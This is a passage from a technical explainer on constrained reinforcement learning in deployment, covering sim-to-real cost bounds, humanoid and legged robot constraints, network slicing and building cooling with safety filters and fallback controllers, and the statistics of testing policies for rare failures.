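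As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound the difference between simulated and real cost:

$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_C^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D.$$

Here $J_C^{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost over the simulated variations, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which expected future cost can change with the state. The term $\bar D$ is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, weighted by how often the policy visits each situation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, an average error of 0.01 per step allows almost one extra unit of cost.

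Engineers cannot measure $\bar D$ without real data, so SPiDR estimates it by comparing simulators. At each step, it runs several simulators with different physical parameters from the same state and action. It then adds the variance of their predictions, times a chosen weight, to the cost, so the agent learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ. Any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training.

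As and colleagues tested each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on both machines. On the Go1, this also happened with PPO and a primal-dual update. Policies trained with the added penalty met the limit on both machines. The car also earned more reward with the penalty, because it no longer overshot its target. In a simulated version of the car task, ordinary domain randomisation remained unsafe even with a much wider range of throttle settings.

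Disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error they all share. The safety theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the penalty is at least as large as the true error. The method met the limit in a simulated test where the training simulator left out some relevant physics, but that doesn't show that it would catch every omission.

### Humanoid robots

*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used PPO-Lagrangian alone, without a filter or fallback controller, to limit the energy use of BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall, and to keep its left and right steps symmetrical. The multipliers started at zero, so the robot used too much energy early in training, but this happened only in simulation.

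They then ran the trained policies in two other simulators. The table gives average motor power in watts.

| Walking speed | Limit | Training simulator | MuJoCo | Gazebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 2.5 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.15 m/s | 2.9 | 2.24 | 2.71 | 2.97 |
| 0.20 m/s | 3.3 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3.51 |

In Gazebo, power use was 8 to 33 per cent higher than in the training simulator, enough to exceed two of the three limits. On the real robot, the policy with the 2.5-watt limit averaged 1.75 watts over ten runs of ten seconds each, while standard PPO with an energy penalty averaged 3.91 watts. The hardware result is encouraging, but it covers less than two minutes of walking at about one speed.

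Exceeding an energy limit slightly only drains the battery sooner, but a limit on collisions between a robot's own limbs is more closely related to safety. When Huang and colleagues trained with five constraints, none of the three methods they compared met this collision limit, even in simulation. They suggest that the robot's observations made such collisions hard to predict. The version they deployed discouraged self-collision with an ordinary penalty in the reward.

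*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on every step and uses no multiplier. During training, once a quantity such as joint torque or acceleration reaches 70 per cent of its limit, the episode may end early and the agent would lose all later reward. The probability of ending rises further if the agent exceeds the limit. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the resulting policy produced less than half the upper-body acceleration of policies trained with smoothness rewards. The limits only shape what the policy learns, so the method does not block excessive movements after deployment.

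In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a model-based filter that turns a six-legged robot's learned commands into movements that respect hard and soft constraints. Engineers can add constraints during training or deployment. The team tested the robot outdoors, including on stairs and snow-covered slopes.

### Learning on a live network

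Mobile operators can divide a network into "slices", each with its own share of radio capacity and computing power. A service-level agreement sets the performance each slice must deliver. In *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (2021), a policy trained in simulation performed poorly on the real network, so the agent continued learning there.

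*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) combined a multiplier with a fallback controller to make live learning safer. Its agent tried to use few resources while keeping each slice's average performance shortfall below 5 per cent over a day. It started by imitating a rule-based controller that met the agreements but used a lot of capacity. During learning, that controller took over once the day's shortfall so far plus a cautious prediction of the rest reached the limit, which is much the same rule as in SOOPER.

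Tests of the system used a small 4G and 5G network with real smartphones and three applications. The table shows averages over the whole learning period.

| When the rule-based controller takes over | Violations | Resources used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.94% | 29.6% |
| After the shortfall has passed the limit | 0.33% | 30.8% |
| When the predicted total reaches the limit | 0.06% | 29.1% |
| The same, with large errors added to the prediction | 1.03% | 52.9% |

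The multiplier alone left far more violations than the multiplier combined with the fallback, even though every version started from a nearly safe policy. The fallback used almost no extra capacity when the prediction was good. With a bad prediction, the network used about as much capacity as the rule-based controller alone, and violations also rose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022) describes a similar combination, in which the fallback cut violations from as much as 15 per cent to about 1 per cent.

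The experiment ran each 15-minute interval in five seconds. Learning took up to 100,000 intervals, which would take almost three years on a network that adjusts its settings every 15 minutes. Over 1,000 days, a violation rate of 2.94 per cent would mean about 29 days in breach, while a rate of 0.06 per cent would mean less than one day.

### Learning after release

An agent that keeps learning can adapt, but the optimal multiplier may change. If customers start paying double for fast deliveries, the courier's optimal multiplier rises from 1 to 2. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an excess of 0.8 per round, the courier needs about 13 more unsafe rounds to raise its multiplier to 2. *SafeSlice* (2025) notes that a network operator may revise a slice's performance thresholds, which can cause such a change and significantly affect online learning. Its design therefore adds a learned safety layer instead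 of relying on online learning alone.

Cooling systems also change over time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that retrained every day while controlling the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. Temperature sensor readings drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. Dirt and mineral deposits can also reduce a plant's efficiency until someone cleans it.

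This agent used a filter and no multiplier. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 constraints on its actions. A set of neural networks predicted whether each combination would break any of 24 limits on future sensor readings. The agent discarded combinations that failed a cautious version of this prediction, then usually picked the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The building's own control system could still modify the choice.

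Luo and colleagues alternated the agent with the existing controller, usually day by day, for three months at each site. Energy use fell by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. The agent met the sensor limits about as often as the existing controller did.

The researchers had considered penalties but found it very hard to decide how large the penalty for each violation should be. Lagrange multipliers would let the agent learn those sizes, but the plant produced only about 300 data points a day, and the agent would have had to learn up to 24 multipliers by violating constraints in occupied buildings.

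The evidence for learned cooling control is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these tests as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites one production data centre where an agent trained on recorded data reduced energy use by 14 to 21 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

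### Choosing a policy to release

An engineer cannot tell from an asymptotic guarantee which policy to deploy, and the last policy may be worse than an earlier one. The engineer can save several policies during training, called checkpoints, and measure each one's cost with learning switched off.

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost biases the estimate of its cost downward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true expected cost of 30, above a limit of 25. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 and the engineer runs 30 episodes for each checkpoint, the lowest of the 20 averages will typically be about 20, so the chosen policy will appear to meet the limit only by chance. Testing that policy again on new episodes removes the bias, provided the engineer does not choose again after seeing the result.

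The test must also use the policy exactly as it will run. If the engineer replaces random choices with the most probable action, a courier that went fast with probability 0.2 will always go slowly, and one that went fast with probability 0.51 will always go fast. Changes to motor settings, sensors or a safety filter also require a new test.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes screening candidate policies in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular data centre. This catches many bad policies with little effort, but any error in the twin carries over to the test. *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends a later stage called shadow mode, in which the agent receives live sensor data and the operator records its decisions without applying them. The agent would then control a small, non-critical part of the plant.

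Shadow mode is safe, but it tests the agent's decisions only in situations that the existing controller creates. If the agent would gradually let a room overheat, shadow mode might never show how the agent behaves in a hot room.

### How large a test has to be

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

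$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten runs of one policy without a failure, the number in the Go1 experiment, are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in four. If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and an engineer then needs about 470 episodes instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

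A test of the minimum size also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 0.5 per cent of episodes has half the failure rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure.

Testing whether the average cost is within its limit also takes many episodes. Suppose the limit is 25, the true expected cost is 22 and the standard deviation is 30. A test of about 270 episodes has only an even chance of showing with 95 per cent confidence that the policy is feasible. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 1,080 episodes. Training with a stricter limit makes the test easier to pass but reduces reward somewhat.

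These calculations assume that the test episodes are independent and resemble actual use. Three hundred runs on one dry afternoon provide little evidence about performance on ice. The calculations also assume a fixed policy, so they don't cover an agent that retrains every day. The operator of such an agent needs a safeguard that works for any policy, or must test each new version before it takes control.

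### When the average hides a disaster

Under an expected-cost limit, many small harms are interchangeable with one large harm of the same total cost. If a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for a minor bump and 1,000 for a serious collision, a limit of 2 on expected daily cost allows an average of either two bumps a day or one serious collision every 500 days.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
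| Minor bumps | 2 every day | none |
| Serious collisions | none | on 1 day in 500 |
| Expected daily cost | 2 | 2 |
| Serious collisions a year in a fleet of 1,000 | 0 | about 730 |
| Chance that 300 test days show no cost at all | 0% | 55% |

Both policies are feasible, and B will probably look better in testing. A separate limit on serious collisions would prevent a policy from offsetting them by avoiding bumps, but that limit's multiplier could still rise only after serious collisions.

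A higher cost for collisions would also tighten the constraint. At 100,000 per collision, the limit of 2 allows one collision in 50,000 days. Demonstrating such a low rate takes about 150,000 days without a collision, or five months with a fleet of 1,000 robots, so the company would have to deploy the fleet before it could show that the robots meet the limit.

Engineers can get more data by limiting how often a warning sign occurs, such as the robot passing too close to a person. If one near miss in 100 becomes a collision, one collision in 50,000 days corresponds to one near miss in 500 days, and 1,500 days without a near miss are enough to show that near misses are that rare. This estimate becomes unreliable if the ratio changes, which may happen as the agent learns to avoid whatever the engineers count as a near miss.

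A constraint on an average can also allow behaviour that is unwanted but not disastrous. For example, a robot can meet a minimum average speed while constantly speeding up and slowing down, as Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) point out in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. They trained a network to output a different multiplier for each state, which gives closer control over the robot's behaviour at each moment.

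### When a multiplier is enough

A Lagrangian method is a reasonable choice when the limit applies to an average, a small excess does little damage, and engineers can test the final policy before relying on it. BRUCE's energy limit fits this description. The method also suits constraints that an untrained agent cannot satisfy. Bohez and colleagues required a minimum level of success at the task, which no agent reaches before it has learned the task, so they could not use methods that need a feasible initial policy.

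A hard safeguard is necessary when a single violation could injure someone or destroy equipment, or when an agent learns on a live system whose users cannot tolerate violations early in training. Training longer or tuning the multiplier better does not remove this need.

The main objections to filters are that they reduce performance and depend on models that may be wrong. The cooling project supports both. When its constraints conflicted, the filter sometimes permitted no action at all. It also blocked some actions that the existing controller took routinely, and the engineers had to relax several limits. In early versions of the prediction model, the predictions barely depended on the agent's actions, because the existing controller had rarely varied those actions in the training data. A filter built on such a model cannot distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

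A safeguard for one constraint can also cause violations of another. Liu, Choi and Han scaled down the slices' requests whenever their total exceeded the network's capacity. This enforced the capacity limit but left some slices with too few resources, and 3.66 per cent of service agreements failed. Their coordinated method, which took service quality into account when adjusting requests, had no failures.

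These are reasons to design filters carefully, but a multiplier is still not an adequate substitute where one failure is unacceptable. Filters also don't always reduce performance. The cooling agent saved energy with its filter, and the network agent with a good fallback used slightly less capacity than the one without. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites a cooling system in which correcting the agent's actions led to much less overheating than reward penalties did, and still saved substantial power.

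Software can enforce limits on the action itself, such as a cap on motor torque or a permitted range for a water-temperature setting, every time and with hardly any model of the system. Limits on what happens next, such as a room's temperature in an hour, require a prediction. Engineers can use a filter or fallback for dangerous outcomes they can predict, and leave limits on averages, such as average energy use, to a Lagrange multiplier.

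The hardest cases are machines with no simple safe action. A cooling plant can return to its old controller within minutes, but a humanoid that stops mid-step may fall on someone. Its fallback controller must be able to bring it to a stable stance from whatever state the learned policy has left it in, and that controller needs testing too.
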